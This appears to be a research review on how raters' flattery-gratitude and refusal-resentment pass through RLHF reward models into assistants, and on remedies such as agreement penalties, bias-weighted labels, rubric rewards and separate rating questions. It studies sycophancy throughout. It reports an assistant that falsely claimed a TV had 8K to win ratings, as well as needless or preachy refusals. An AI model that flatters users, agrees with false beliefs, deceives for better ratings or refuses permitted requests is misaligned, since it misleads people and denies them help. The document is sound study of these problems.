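Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive the same multiplier for a shift caused by raters' moods. With β at 0.1, the 0.12-point shift in their illustration would raise a behaviour from 10% of answers to about 27%.

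Blame has the opposite effect. If raters' resentment takes 0.2 points off a certain kind of refusal, training would cut its share from 10% to about 1.5%, removing justified refusals along with needless ones.

These figures rest on strong assumptions. The reward model has to learn the leaning exactly, whereas a real one might miss it or reward another feature instead, such as length. The leaning has to be the same for every request. The spread of quality has to be the same among answers with compliments as among those without. Training also has to reach the ideal solution.

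The last assumption matters because developers often stop far short of that solution. Best-of-N, in which the developer samples N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, optimises much less strongly. If everything else about the answers makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, keeping the best of 16 would raise the share with a compliment from 10% to only 13% or 14%, because other qualities usually decide which answer wins. The 45% is therefore better read as the point training is heading towards than as a forecast.

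Training can enlarge a bias in the labels, as an experiment with simulated labels shows. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) took questions on which people tend to make a known mistake and created labels that favoured the mistaken answer three times out of four. Before training, their language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. After they trained a reward model on the labels and the language model on its scores, that fell to 1.8%, even though a quarter of the labels favoured the correct answer. With evenly split labels, the figure was 47.9%. The simulated bias was much stronger than any found for flattery.

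### When training makes an assistant more agreeable

Real responses differ in many ways at once, so a developer can't usually read off the effect of training from one score gap. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general result. They considered requests in which the user implies something false, and let g be 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. For any such request, the ideal solution changes the average of g by

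Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the responses that the starting model would write, and the covariance is over the same responses. (The paper uses β for the inverse of this quantity.) The covariance is positive if agreeing responses tend to have high values of exp(r/β), so training makes the assistant more agreeable exactly when agreement is overrepresented among the high-scoring responses it could already produce. The same formula holds if g stands for a compliment, an apology or a lecture.

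Because g is either 0 or 1, we can rewrite the change as

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share of agreeing responses, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among them, and m₀ is the average among the corrections. For the compliments, p is 0.1 and m₁ is 7.4 times m₀, which gives the same rise of 35 percentage points as before. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a model that almost never agrees with a given mistake. Such a model gives training very little to amplify, even if the reward model would love an agreeing response.

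When training is weak, the condition simplifies, and agreement increases if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections, a difference Shapira and colleagues call a mean reward gap. When training is strong, the exponential gives the highest scores most of the influence, so comparing averages can give the wrong prediction. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so weak training (β = 2) makes the assistant more agreeable. With stronger training (β = 1), the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh the agreeing responses, and agreement falls.

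In the more worrying reverse case, a few unusually persuasive responses that endorse the user's mistake could make agreement grow, even though such responses usually score badly. A developer who compared only average scores would not anticipate this. Sharma and colleagues relied on much the same selection of high-scoring responses when they used a preference model to pick out convincing falsehoods.

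Shapira and colleagues also traced the mean gap to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create it. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap equals the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins such a comparison. If raters favor the agreeing response 55–45 in every such comparison, the gap is 0.2, as in the first example.

Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score than corrections. Suppose nine in ten of them beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, because the formula gives a very low score to a response that almost always loses. So the 59% win rate that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for more agreeable responses does not settle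 whether training on those labels would make an assistant more agreeable. The labels are an even less reliable guide to the scores when choices don't fit the formula. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four responses in which the labels leaned towards agreement and the best-fitting scores leaned slightly against it.

None of this depends on why raters lean towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement supportive or may share the user's mistaken belief. Only the first explanation could involve anything like gratitude. They conjecture that shared mistakes matter most when the person who writes a request also labels the responses, but they did not test this.

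### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure the gap in practice, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user either offers a mistaken guess ("I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure") or challenges a correct answer. For each request they generated 128 responses, half with instructions to support the user's view and half with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of requests, the responses meant to support the user had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

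So the reward models scored the correction higher on most requests. Even the 30–40% may not all reflect a preference for agreement. The two sets of instructions probably produced different styles, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model may have scored an encouraging or confident tone above a corrective one. They did not control for length or for how positive the responses sounded. One of the requests they print asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a factual error.

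They then checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. When they used best-of-N with a different language model, larger values of N led to more agreement on requests where the gap favoured agreement, and less on the others. A result like this was likely, since the same reward model had sorted the requests and picked the winning responses. But the sorting relied on responses written under instructions to agree or disagree, so the test does show that the gap carries over to responses a model writes without such instructions.

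If the gap favours agreement on some requests and correction on others, training could make an assistant more or less sycophantic overall. Shapira and colleagues found that one public model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before. Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy rose in fewer than half of their comparisons, and Anthropic's preference model showed no general preference for responses that risked "disempowering" users.

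In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) largely avoided the problem of style by changing the user's message. They started with questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion to the message and scored the answers again. Five reward models switched to the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The model that topped a standard leaderboard switched in 31%.

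Some of these switches were probably just instability. Fein and colleagues also tried adding the correct answer as the user's suggestion, which should never make a reward model switch away from it. The oldest of the five still did so 40% of the time, so its 63% is poor evidence of deference. A model from the Allen Institute for AI shows deference much more clearly. It switched away from the correct answer less than 1% of the time when the user suggested that answer, and 58% of the time when the user suggested a wrong one.

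Both studies concern agreement with users about facts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warned that a reward model could learn to favour such agreement just because users are often right.

### Flattery compared with other features

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to testing praise. They studied five features of responses: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they built a matched pair of responses to each of 100 requests. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it again. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions, the marks of rewriting should not have favored either. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three LLM judges.

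Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but the difference in sign seems more important, because it means that people on average slightly disliked the features the model rewarded. Reward models also disagreed with the human majority on about 39% of pairs.

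These averages mostly reflect style, including length and jargon, which have little to do with blame or praise. Reward models chose the longer version 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people, and the version with more jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21% for people.

Jargon shows how a reward model can learn a preference that people don't share. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, the labels favoured it 54.4% of the time, most likely because jargon often accompanies expertise, which raters had other reasons to prefer. People who saw the same content with and without jargon clearly preferred the version without it, but the reward models had apparently learned to score the jargon itself favourably. A reward model could learn to favour compliments in the same way if friendly answers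 in its training data also tended to be more thorough. Someone looking at its scores could then wrongly conclude that compliments had swayed the raters.

The flattery results look quite different from the averages. The rewritten responses validated the user's opinion and copied the user's language. The paper's example also praises an "insightful question", so the feature combines agreement with praise. People chose the more flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it about as often or slightly less, but the LLM judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

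People do not seem to have agreed about the flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate for the pairs that had a clear majority, counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. The rate for flattery was 74.1%, and three people flipping coins would average 75%. This makes it hard to interpret the paper's finding that the reward models disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of flattery pairs. If the majority's choices were close to random, even a perfect reward model would have disagreed with about half of them.

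The people were also strangers reading replies to someone else's opinion. Their indifference fits the idea that third-party raters get little pleasure from flattery aimed at another person, but we can't infer from it how the person being flattered would have voted.

A model that stands in for human raters can therefore favour flattery much more than people do. This was true of the LLM judges in this study but not of the reward models. A reward model trained on such judges' choices could easily learn the same preference and reward flattery more than human raters did. But reward models do not always diverge from people in the same direction. The ones in this study overrated vague answers, whereas those that Zheng and colleagues tested often gave low scores to the vague replies that people had liked.

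To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as vagueness or jargon, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing response, and trained the models to keep preferring the winner. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by about 23 and 17 percentage points.

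For flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −11 to +19 points, so the fix may have helped, hurt or done nothing. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, since the reward models already chose flattery slightly less often than people did. The training examples may also have taught little about flattery, because the flattering response was already the rejected one in its pair before GPT-4o edited it. A reward model could get such an example right by recognising the better answer and ignoring the flattery, which it could not do if the two responses differed only in flattery.

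### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and adjust its scores. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from making the assistant more agreeable than it was at the start:

λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

For the compliments, this gives 0.1 × ln(7.4), or 0.2 points. The penalty cancels the compliments' lead, so they stay at 10% of answers. It changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible while keeping the assistant no more agreeable than the starting model. Calculating λ for every request would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one penalty for all requests.

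They did not test this correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward made the responses chosen by best-of-N less sycophantic. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which people often express indirectly through emphasis or omission. If the detector makes systematic errors, training may produce responses that agree with the user in ways the detector misses.

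Even a perfect detector would only keep sycophancy at its starting level. In the models Yang and colleagues studied, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, so preventing a further rise would have made little difference.

The developer also needs to know when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues tried to correct biases in a reward model without this information. They looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a given bias, and removed it. This worked fairly well for length and for an unfair penalty on hedged answers, without noticeably reducing general accuracy. For agreement, they found no setting that made the reward model defer less to mistaken users without making something else worse, such as reducing its support for users who were right.

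Cruder corrections can also create the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, trained not to favour long answers, instead penalised them, sometimes preferring a wrong answer to a correct but wordy one. A general penalty on praise could similarly teach an assistant to withhold deserved encouragement.

The equivalent correction for blame would be a bonus for responses that raters mark down out of resentment, such as justified refusals. None of these studies tested this, and the developer would first have to decide which refusals were justified.

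### Giving doubtful labels less weight

Horter and colleagues corrected the labels before the reward model could learn from them. An LLM judge estimates the probability, D, that a rater's choice reflects a known bias. The method turns this into a weight between 0 and 1 and puts the weight into the usual formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w × (r(A) − r(B))), where w = sigmoid(k(θ − D))

The developer chooses θ, the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half, and k, which sets how sharply it falls. A label with a weight near 1 counts as usual. When the weight is near 0, the formula predicts close to a coin flip whatever the scores are, so the label has little influence on them. Three doubtful labels with a weight of 0.1 each initially push the scores, together, a third as hard as one trusted label with a weight of 0.9, so a minority of trusted labels can outweigh a majority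 of doubtful ones.

When labels favoured the mistaken answer three to one, the final model's accuracy was 67.6% with the method and 1.8% without it, compared with 42.4% before training. At five to one, accuracy with the method was still 53.5%. Giving every label the same lower weight did not help, so the improvement came from telling good labels from bad ones.

That ability came from the judge. Horter and colleagues broke down the results by type of bias. Accuracy improved by over 80 points where the judge could identify the biased answer more than 85% of the time, but by a point or less where it did little better than chance. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those.

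The experiment covered errors of reasoning, not blame or praise. In the Linda problem, for example, people read about a woman who studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Most think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which can't be true. Their answer is enough to show the mistake, but a rater's rejection of a curt refusal isn't, since the refusal may have deserved to lose. The judge could assess whether the refusal was right, but then the label would depend mainly on the judge's opinion of refusals.

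Current judges are also biased. A judge that picks the flattering response in 75–85% of pairs is poorly suited to spotting raters who were flattered. GPT-4o penalised ethical refusals much less than Arena users did, so if it were used to identify resentful users, it might discount many fair complaints. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend the practice on the grounds that psychologists have documented these reasoning errors for decades, but that defence would be harder to make for annoyance at being lectured.

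### Rewards built from a rubric

An ordinary reward model outputs only a score, so a developer may not notice that it has learned to reward flattery. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward that a developer can inspect. They started with Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, and had a language model turn it into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving needlessly harsh feedback. Their experiments used 89 of these. A language model scores a response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

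To measure sycophancy, the grader removes the user's opinion from the request, gets a new response and checks whether the model's judgement has changed. Praise alone does not count as sycophancy, since it may be deserved, but the score goes up if an assistant calls a poem excellent only when the user says they like it.

To set the weights, Gaebler and colleagues gave three language models the full constitution, had each one rank responses by how well they followed it, and found the weights that best predicted each model's rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy, so the weight on sycophancy should have been negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS 20B, close to zero for Qwen3 14B, and positive for Gemma 3 12B, which means that Gemma's rankings favored sycophancy even though the model had been given the constitution.

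No human rater took part in those rankings, so gratitude for a compliment could not have directly influenced them. Gemma may have learned the tendency from human writing or from earlier training on human preferences. The weight is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers estimated 89 weights, many for related behaviours, from about 800 rankings. But the result gives developers a reason to check AI-generated labels for flattery as carefully as human ones.

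Once developers can see the weight, they can change it. Gaebler and colleagues added penalties for sycophancy, used the new reward to select responses, and trained each model to imitate the selected ones. They then asked the models to rate poems and mathematical solutions out of five, with the user saying they either liked or disliked the work. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The difference also shrank for written arguments, which the training had not included. Some difference remained even with the strongest penalty, partly because the grader makes mistakes.

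They also tried fixing the signs in advance, so that desirable behaviours could never have negative weights and undesirable ones could never have positive weights, and the results were similar. A fixed sign would have prevented Gemma's rankings from rewarding sycophancy directly, but the weight could still have been zero, which wouldn't discourage sycophancy. Sycophancy might also be rewarded somewhat through a related criterion with a positive weight, such as one for considerate replies. The researchers selected from a fixed set of responses, so they don't know whether harder training would lead a model to exploit the rubric.

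For blame, the main weakness of a fixed sign is that it does not limit the size of a weight. If irritated raters penalise needless lecturing twice as much as they should, the weight on lecturing will have the correct sign but twice the correct size.

A rubric may be better at keeping out a bias that none of its criteria measure. Gaebler and colleagues tested this by altering a growing share of job-recommendation labels to favour the stereotypical job for a man or a woman. As that share grew, assistants trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotypical recommendations. Assistants trained with the rubric changed little, with or without fixed signs, because the rubric could show that a model treated men and women differently but not which job it steered each towards.

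The same design could test the effect of resentment. A researcher could alter a known share of labels to penalize curt but justified refusals, as irritated raters might, and train both kinds of reward model on the result. A reward model whose rubric has no criterion for curtness should pass on less of the simulated irritation than an ordinary one. It might still pass on some by giving too much weight to criteria for helpfulness, since a refusal scores badly on those whatever its tone.

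## Changing how feedback is collected

A developer who corrects finished labels has to guess which ones were influenced by resentment or gratitude. It may be easier to keep these reactions from affecting the labels by changing who rates, when they rate or what question they answer. Researchers have tested some of these changes, though usually for other purposes.

### Separate questions for accuracy, tone and refusing

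If raters can give only one verdict on a refusal, they have to combine their judgments of whether the assistant should have refused, whether what it wrote is true and whether it was rude. They can object to the rudeness only by voting against the whole response. Separate questions let them record that objection separately and leave them less freedom to decide what "better" means.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) comes closest to a direct test. Crowdworkers compared responses separately for helpfulness and safety, and the researchers also collected overall preferences for comparison. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on the overall preference. When the researchers inspected a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones and fewer than 80% of the overall ones. A model trained on the overall preferences gained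 much less in safety, but it was also trained with a simpler method, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

Higher agreement among annotators doesn't show that the attitude effect shrank, because people who all resent the same refusal also agree with each other. Removing the work of annotators who often disagree with the rest can also raise agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, after the researchers clarified their guidelines and their supplier removed such annotators' work.

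Raters find some questions much easier than others. For *SORRY-Bench* (2024), six annotators marked 100 responses as refusing or complying, and their agreement averaged about 0.9. For *SHARD* (2026), crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses or declared a tie, and their agreement was 0.48 on a similar scale. The tasks differ in other ways, but raters' feelings plausibly affect judgments of helpfulness more than judgments of refusal.

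Instructions can also tell raters what to ignore. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), raters scored helpfulness from 0 to 3 without considering safety or moral responsibility, so a plain refusal scored at or near the bottom even when refusing was right. This approach works only if a separate safety score rewards correct refusals.

Researchers at OpenAI went further and replaced most of the human judgement. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, warned that vague instructions leave annotators to rely on personal biases. In one of their experiments, some annotators favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The researchers therefore broke the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements, for example that a response contains a short apology, refuses, or criticises the user's values. A language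 model estimated the probability, φ, that each statement was true of a response, and the assistant trained on

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

A written policy specified which kinds of requests the model should refuse, and the researchers fitted the weights to rankings that followed the policy. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the resulting model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels and 95.8 for one trained only on helpfulness data. The human safety labels therefore lowered the score on this measure.

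The experiment shows that a developer can reward a refusal and penalise its tone separately. A model answered the questions, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether human raters can judge the two separately. Agreement with the researchers' own answers also depended heavily on the model's size, ranging from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest.

Separate scores take longer to collect, and someone has to decide how much each one counts. Anthropic collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that when the company gave harmlessness too much influence, its models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

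### The guidelines against "preachy" responses

Some companies' official rating standards cover annoying traits such as preachiness. Business Insider's *Is your chatbot judging you?* (10 July 2025) described leaked training documents from contractors working on projects for Google and Meta. In a Google project called Mint, run by Scale AI's Outlier, contractors rated how preachy responses were. A response counted as preachy if it urged users to change their point of view, assumed bad intent, judged them or pushed an opinion they hadn't asked for. The word "preach" appeared 123 times in the Mint documents. Meta declined to comment, and Google, Scale AI and Alignerr, another contracting company, did not respond.

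There is a good case for such a rule. In one of Mint's examples, a user asks whether it is worse to be homeless or to get the wrong sandwich. In the preachy reply, the assistant lectures the user for making the comparison and doesn't answer an easy question. Malihe Alikhani, who studies AI at Northeastern University, told Business Insider that moralising can backfire with people who want a chatbot that won't judge them. A written definition is also better than relying on each rater's private irritation, because raters can apply it to the same faults and outsiders can criticise it.

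But Mint's definition goes beyond tone to include urging users to change their point of view, which a response does when it corrects a false belief. If raters penalise such corrections, they reward agreement. Nvidia's annotators, by contrast, had instructions to prefer responses that push back on false premises. Mint also listed "It is important to remember" as a preachy phrase, though it could introduce a necessary warning about sleeping pills.

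The guidelines also treated long explanations of why the assistant can't answer as preachy. In May 2025, Anthropic similarly instructed Claude not to explain its refusals because this "comes across as preachy and annoying". But in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people rated refusals higher when they included a reason. Perhaps users like a short reason but not a lecture, in which case a rule against explanations is too broad.

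Alikhani also worried that assistants trained to avoid judgement could become flat and emotionless, and that users might not notice how much such an assistant still steers a conversation. According to Business Insider, the companies also hoped that friendlier bots would increase engagement, but a response can keep people chatting without being good for them. The article does not compare models trained with and without the guidelines.

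A single scale can also mix up annoyance with refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) used an LLM judge that graded responses to harmless requests from 1 (no refusal) to 5. Scolding the user or ending the conversation earned a 5, and the judge had to choose the worst grade that applied. A response that scolded the user in one sentence and then offered a useful alternative could therefore get the same grade as one that ended the conversation. Separate scores for annoyance and refusal would preserve the difference.

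### Teaching raters a different standard

New instructions help only if people follow them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using a simple computer game. A van moves around a grid, gaining or losing points, and earns a large bonus for reaching its destination. Participants learned the scoring and then compared pairs of short paths.

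There are at least two sensible ways to compare the paths. One van may have collected more coins, while the other is better placed to reach the destination. The researchers tried to get some participants to choose by points so far and others by the best final score still possible. They tried three methods:

- Showing the numbers: participants saw the relevant quantity beside each path, without any instruction to use it.
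- Training: participants learned to calculate the quantity and practised with feedback.
- Rewording the question: instead of "Which path do you prefer?", participants saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule, first in the control group and then with the change.

| Change | Points so far | Best possible final score |
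|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the numbers and training them both had clear effects. Rewording the question had a smaller effect for points so far and none for the final score. The trained participants also saw a question that named their rule, so some of the training effect may come from the wording. The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the other two had nine or ten. The significance tests treated each person's roughly 50 choices as separate observations, so the results of the two smaller experiments are less certain than the tests indicate.

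Trained participants followed a standard they didn't fully share. When asked how often they agreed that the path with more points so far was better, they averaged 4.2 out of 7. This is encouraging for a developer who wants raters to credit a justified refusal they dislike. But about a quarter of the participants' choices didn't match the rule, and following it more closely didn't guarantee better training data. Reward models trained on the choices of people who had learned to count points so far often performed poorly, which the researchers attributed to the rule itself.

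Training can also tire people. In a follow-up, participants learned a rule in the van game and then applied it to a new game about a spaceship. The share of choices that matched the rule rose from 60.0% to 86.3% when the rule was based on points so far, but stayed at about 73% when it was based on the best final score. People who learned the second, harder rule reported more difficulty concentrating. They also had less room to improve, since the control group already made choices that matched it most of the time.

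These results apply only partly to conversation. The game had an exact score, but developers cannot display the true quality of two pieces of advice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues described showing the numbers as a proof of concept, and thought people might find a rule such as counting the points so far hard to grasp when judging language models. The van also never insulted anyone, and raters may find an accusation of theft harder to ignore than coins. The experiments show that people can replace one way of comparing outcomes with another, but not that they can set aside resentment.

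The nearest equivalent in conversation is a list of what a good answer should contain. For *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, student annotators read such a list for each request, picked the five features that mattered most, and then chose a response. They agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. There was no comparison group without a list, so we can't tell whether the list helped. A language model wrote some of the features, and a feature such as "validates the user's feelings" would encourage the bias that a developer wants to avoid.

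Rewording the question takes little effort, so it is worth testing anyway. A developer could replace "Which response would you rather receive?" with "Which response better follows the guidelines?" and see whether ratings change for refusals that accuse the user. Raters' beliefs about how their answers will be used may also matter. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who thought they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it better norms.

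### Ratings by strangers

Having strangers rate responses should remove much of the gratitude for flattery and the self-serving bias, though perhaps not indignation on the user's behalf. Nobody seems to have measured how much these reactions weaken when a stranger rates the same pair of responses.

The main drawback is lost context, though users could write a sentence or two about what they needed. Strangers would also have to read private conversations, which many users would reasonably refuse to allow.

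In a conversation of several turns, the user has to pick a response at each turn, which determines how the conversation continues, but a stranger could later judge the saved pairs to provide the training labels. Flattered users would then no longer supply the labels, though users would still influence which conversations exist. Hiding the model's name, as Arena and *SHARD* do, also makes it harder for raters to punish a company they dislike.

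### Ratings after the consequences are known

Users often rate advice before they find out whether it works, when they may still be grateful for a pleasant falsehood. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem mainly with shopping assistants that knew the products' features and customers who had to ask about them.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the assistant admits this, the customer buys nothing, which the researchers scored as 0. If it falsely claims that one model has 8K, the customer buys a product that fails the requirement, which scores −1. But before delivery, a customer who is 90% convinced by the claim expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8, if a suitable product at the best price scores 1. The customer would therefore rate the lie above the honest answer if asked immediately, but below it if asked after delivery.

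Waiting for real deliveries is slow, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A language model played the customer, decided what to buy, learned whether the product met the requirement, and only then chose between two services. The simulated outcome must not depend on the assistant's claims, because the assistant could then improve its ratings by misleading the simulation. An inaccurate simulation would still produce errors, but the assistant could not gain by causing them.

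The researchers trained one assistant on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, then tested both with 200 people. Each person rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. People who had bought nothing received no new information.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
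| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants were almost equally popular before people knew the outcome. Yet people who used the first would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss serious faults, at least when people can't check an assistant's claims.

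This result is weaker evidence about gratitude. Customers may simply have believed the false claims, and the training labels came from a language model, which had no real purchase to be grateful for. The method should still reduce gratitude that depends on a false belief, because learning the outcome corrects the belief.

Delaying feedback helps less when users never learn that they were wrong. In the study of rated Claude conversations, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. A justified refusal also has no visible benefit, since the person sees only what they didn't get. Outcomes can also lead to unfair blame. If good investment advice loses money through bad luck, the user may give the assistant a low rating. Averaging over many simulated outcomes would reduce the effect of luck, but a real user experiences only one.

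### Ties, repeated pairs and reasons

A rater who sees no difference in quality but has to choose may do so based on slight irritation. A "no preference" option removes the need to choose. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties from Anthropic's early work. Ghafouri and colleagues report that adding "I don't know" to opinion surveys dramatically changes the distribution of answers.

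The effect of a tie option also depends on how the developer handles ties. Suppose 100 people compare two equally good responses, one of which is slightly curt. Eighty declare a tie, 15 choose the warmer response and 5 choose the curt one. If the developer discards the ties, the split becomes 75–25 and the fitted score gap is 1.1. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives 55–45 and a gap of 0.2. Discarding ties lets the people with the strongest reactions decide the score, so a tie option could make the attitude effect worse.

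Repeating pairs changes the labels only if the developer acts on the results, for example by giving less weight to answers that keep changing. It also doesn't detect consistent resentment.

Written reasons may also fail to reveal resentment, so asking raters to mark the exact words they object to would probably help more. A developer could then check whether a rater who wrote "accusatory" had marked an accusation or a polite refusal. Raters could also say which criteria matter before they choose, as the annotators for *RMB* did, which makes it harder to invent a standard afterwards. Both methods take extra time, and there is no evidence that either reduces resentment or gratitude in labels.

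### Breaks and task rotation

Breaks might keep the strain of one conversation from affecting how annotators judge the next. Some projects already limit working hours. The crowdworkers for *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful requests, worked eight-hour weekdays with weekends off. Those for *Safe RLHF* had a similar schedule and regular meetings to reduce stress. Neither paper reports whether these measures changed the labels.

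Rotating raters between tasks is less obviously helpful. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that people who move from labelling harmful content to ranking responses could still be strained when they start ranking. In their example, 20% of labels came from strained raters and shifted by 15 points, an average shift of three points across all labels. If rotation spread the strain over 40% of labels and halved its effect on each, the average would still be three points. Rotation would reduce the bias only if people recovered between tasks or if mild strain had disproportionately little effect.

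Datasets rarely record raters' breaks, their workload or what they saw earlier, so a developer would first have to collect this information. It could then assign breaks at random before raters label identical batches, and compare the labels. Breaks are worth providing for the raters' own sake, even if they don't improve the data.

### Whether this discards useful complaints

The main objection to these remedies is that a rater's annoyance may be the best evidence that a response was disrespectful or evasive. A developer who tells raters to ignore their annoyance could end up with an assistant that is accurate but treats people with contempt.

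How serious this is depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three views of that role, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. If raters extend the developer's own judgement, a reaction outside the guidelines is an error. If they provide evidence about what makes a good response, a reaction is useful when it responds to a real fault. If they have the authority to decide how an assistant should behave, a developer who filters out their resentment is overruling them. The paper places Anthropic's early work under the evidence view, partly because the company mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

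Asking raters about tone separately answers much of the objection. Suppose two refusals contain the same information, but one calls the user a thief. If raters ignore tone, they should rate the two equally, and the developer learns nothing about the insult. With a separate question about tone, raters can report the insult without marking the refusal itself as wrong. The developer can also change how much tone counts later without collecting new labels.

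The tone rating is useful only if the developer gives it some weight. Raters may also fail to judge tone separately from other qualities, like the crowdworkers who marked irrelevant responses as less factual. Even if they succeed, a polite, evasive answer could score well on tone. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people rated vague answers that concealed a partial refusal above open refusals. Raters therefore need another question about whether the assistant admits what it is leaving out.

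On the authority view, even this may not be enough, since the developer still sets the weights. A user can say that an insulting refusal should always be ranked lower, but the developer's guidelines may still rank it higher. Overruling the user is easiest to defend when a wrong answer could hurt someone else.

### A protocol for comparing refusals

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant how to open the locked filing cabinet of a colleague who is on holiday. In response A, the assistant refuses and adds that it doesn't help thieves. In response B, it cheerfully gives correct instructions for picking the lock. The developer's policy is to refuse to help open other people's property without their permission.

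| Step | Result in the example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One rater reads only the request and the policy, and decides whether the assistant should refuse. | It should refuse. | Mu and colleagues tied the ideal response to the type of request, but did not test this step with human raters. |
| 2. A second rater, who did not write the request, sees both responses without model names and marks whether each one refuses. | A refuses and B complies. | Tested: annotators for *SORRY-Bench* agreed almost perfectly on this question. |
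| 3. The second rater compares accuracy, ignoring tone and the decision to refuse, and may declare a tie. | Tie: neither gives false information. | Partly tested: *Safe RLHF* found more agreement with separate questions, but about helpfulness and safety. |
| 4. The rater marks whether each response admits what it leaves out. | A does, and B leaves nothing out. | Untested. |
| 5. The rater marks any words that criticise the user or assume bad intent. | A's remark about thieves. | Partly tested: Mu and colleagues used a similar check, with a language model answering. |
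| 6. The rater gives an overall preference. | Possibly B. | Untested as a final step after separate questions. |
| 7. The rater judges 5% of the pairs again in a later session. | – | Ghafouri and colleagues recommend it, but nobody has tested it as part of this protocol. |

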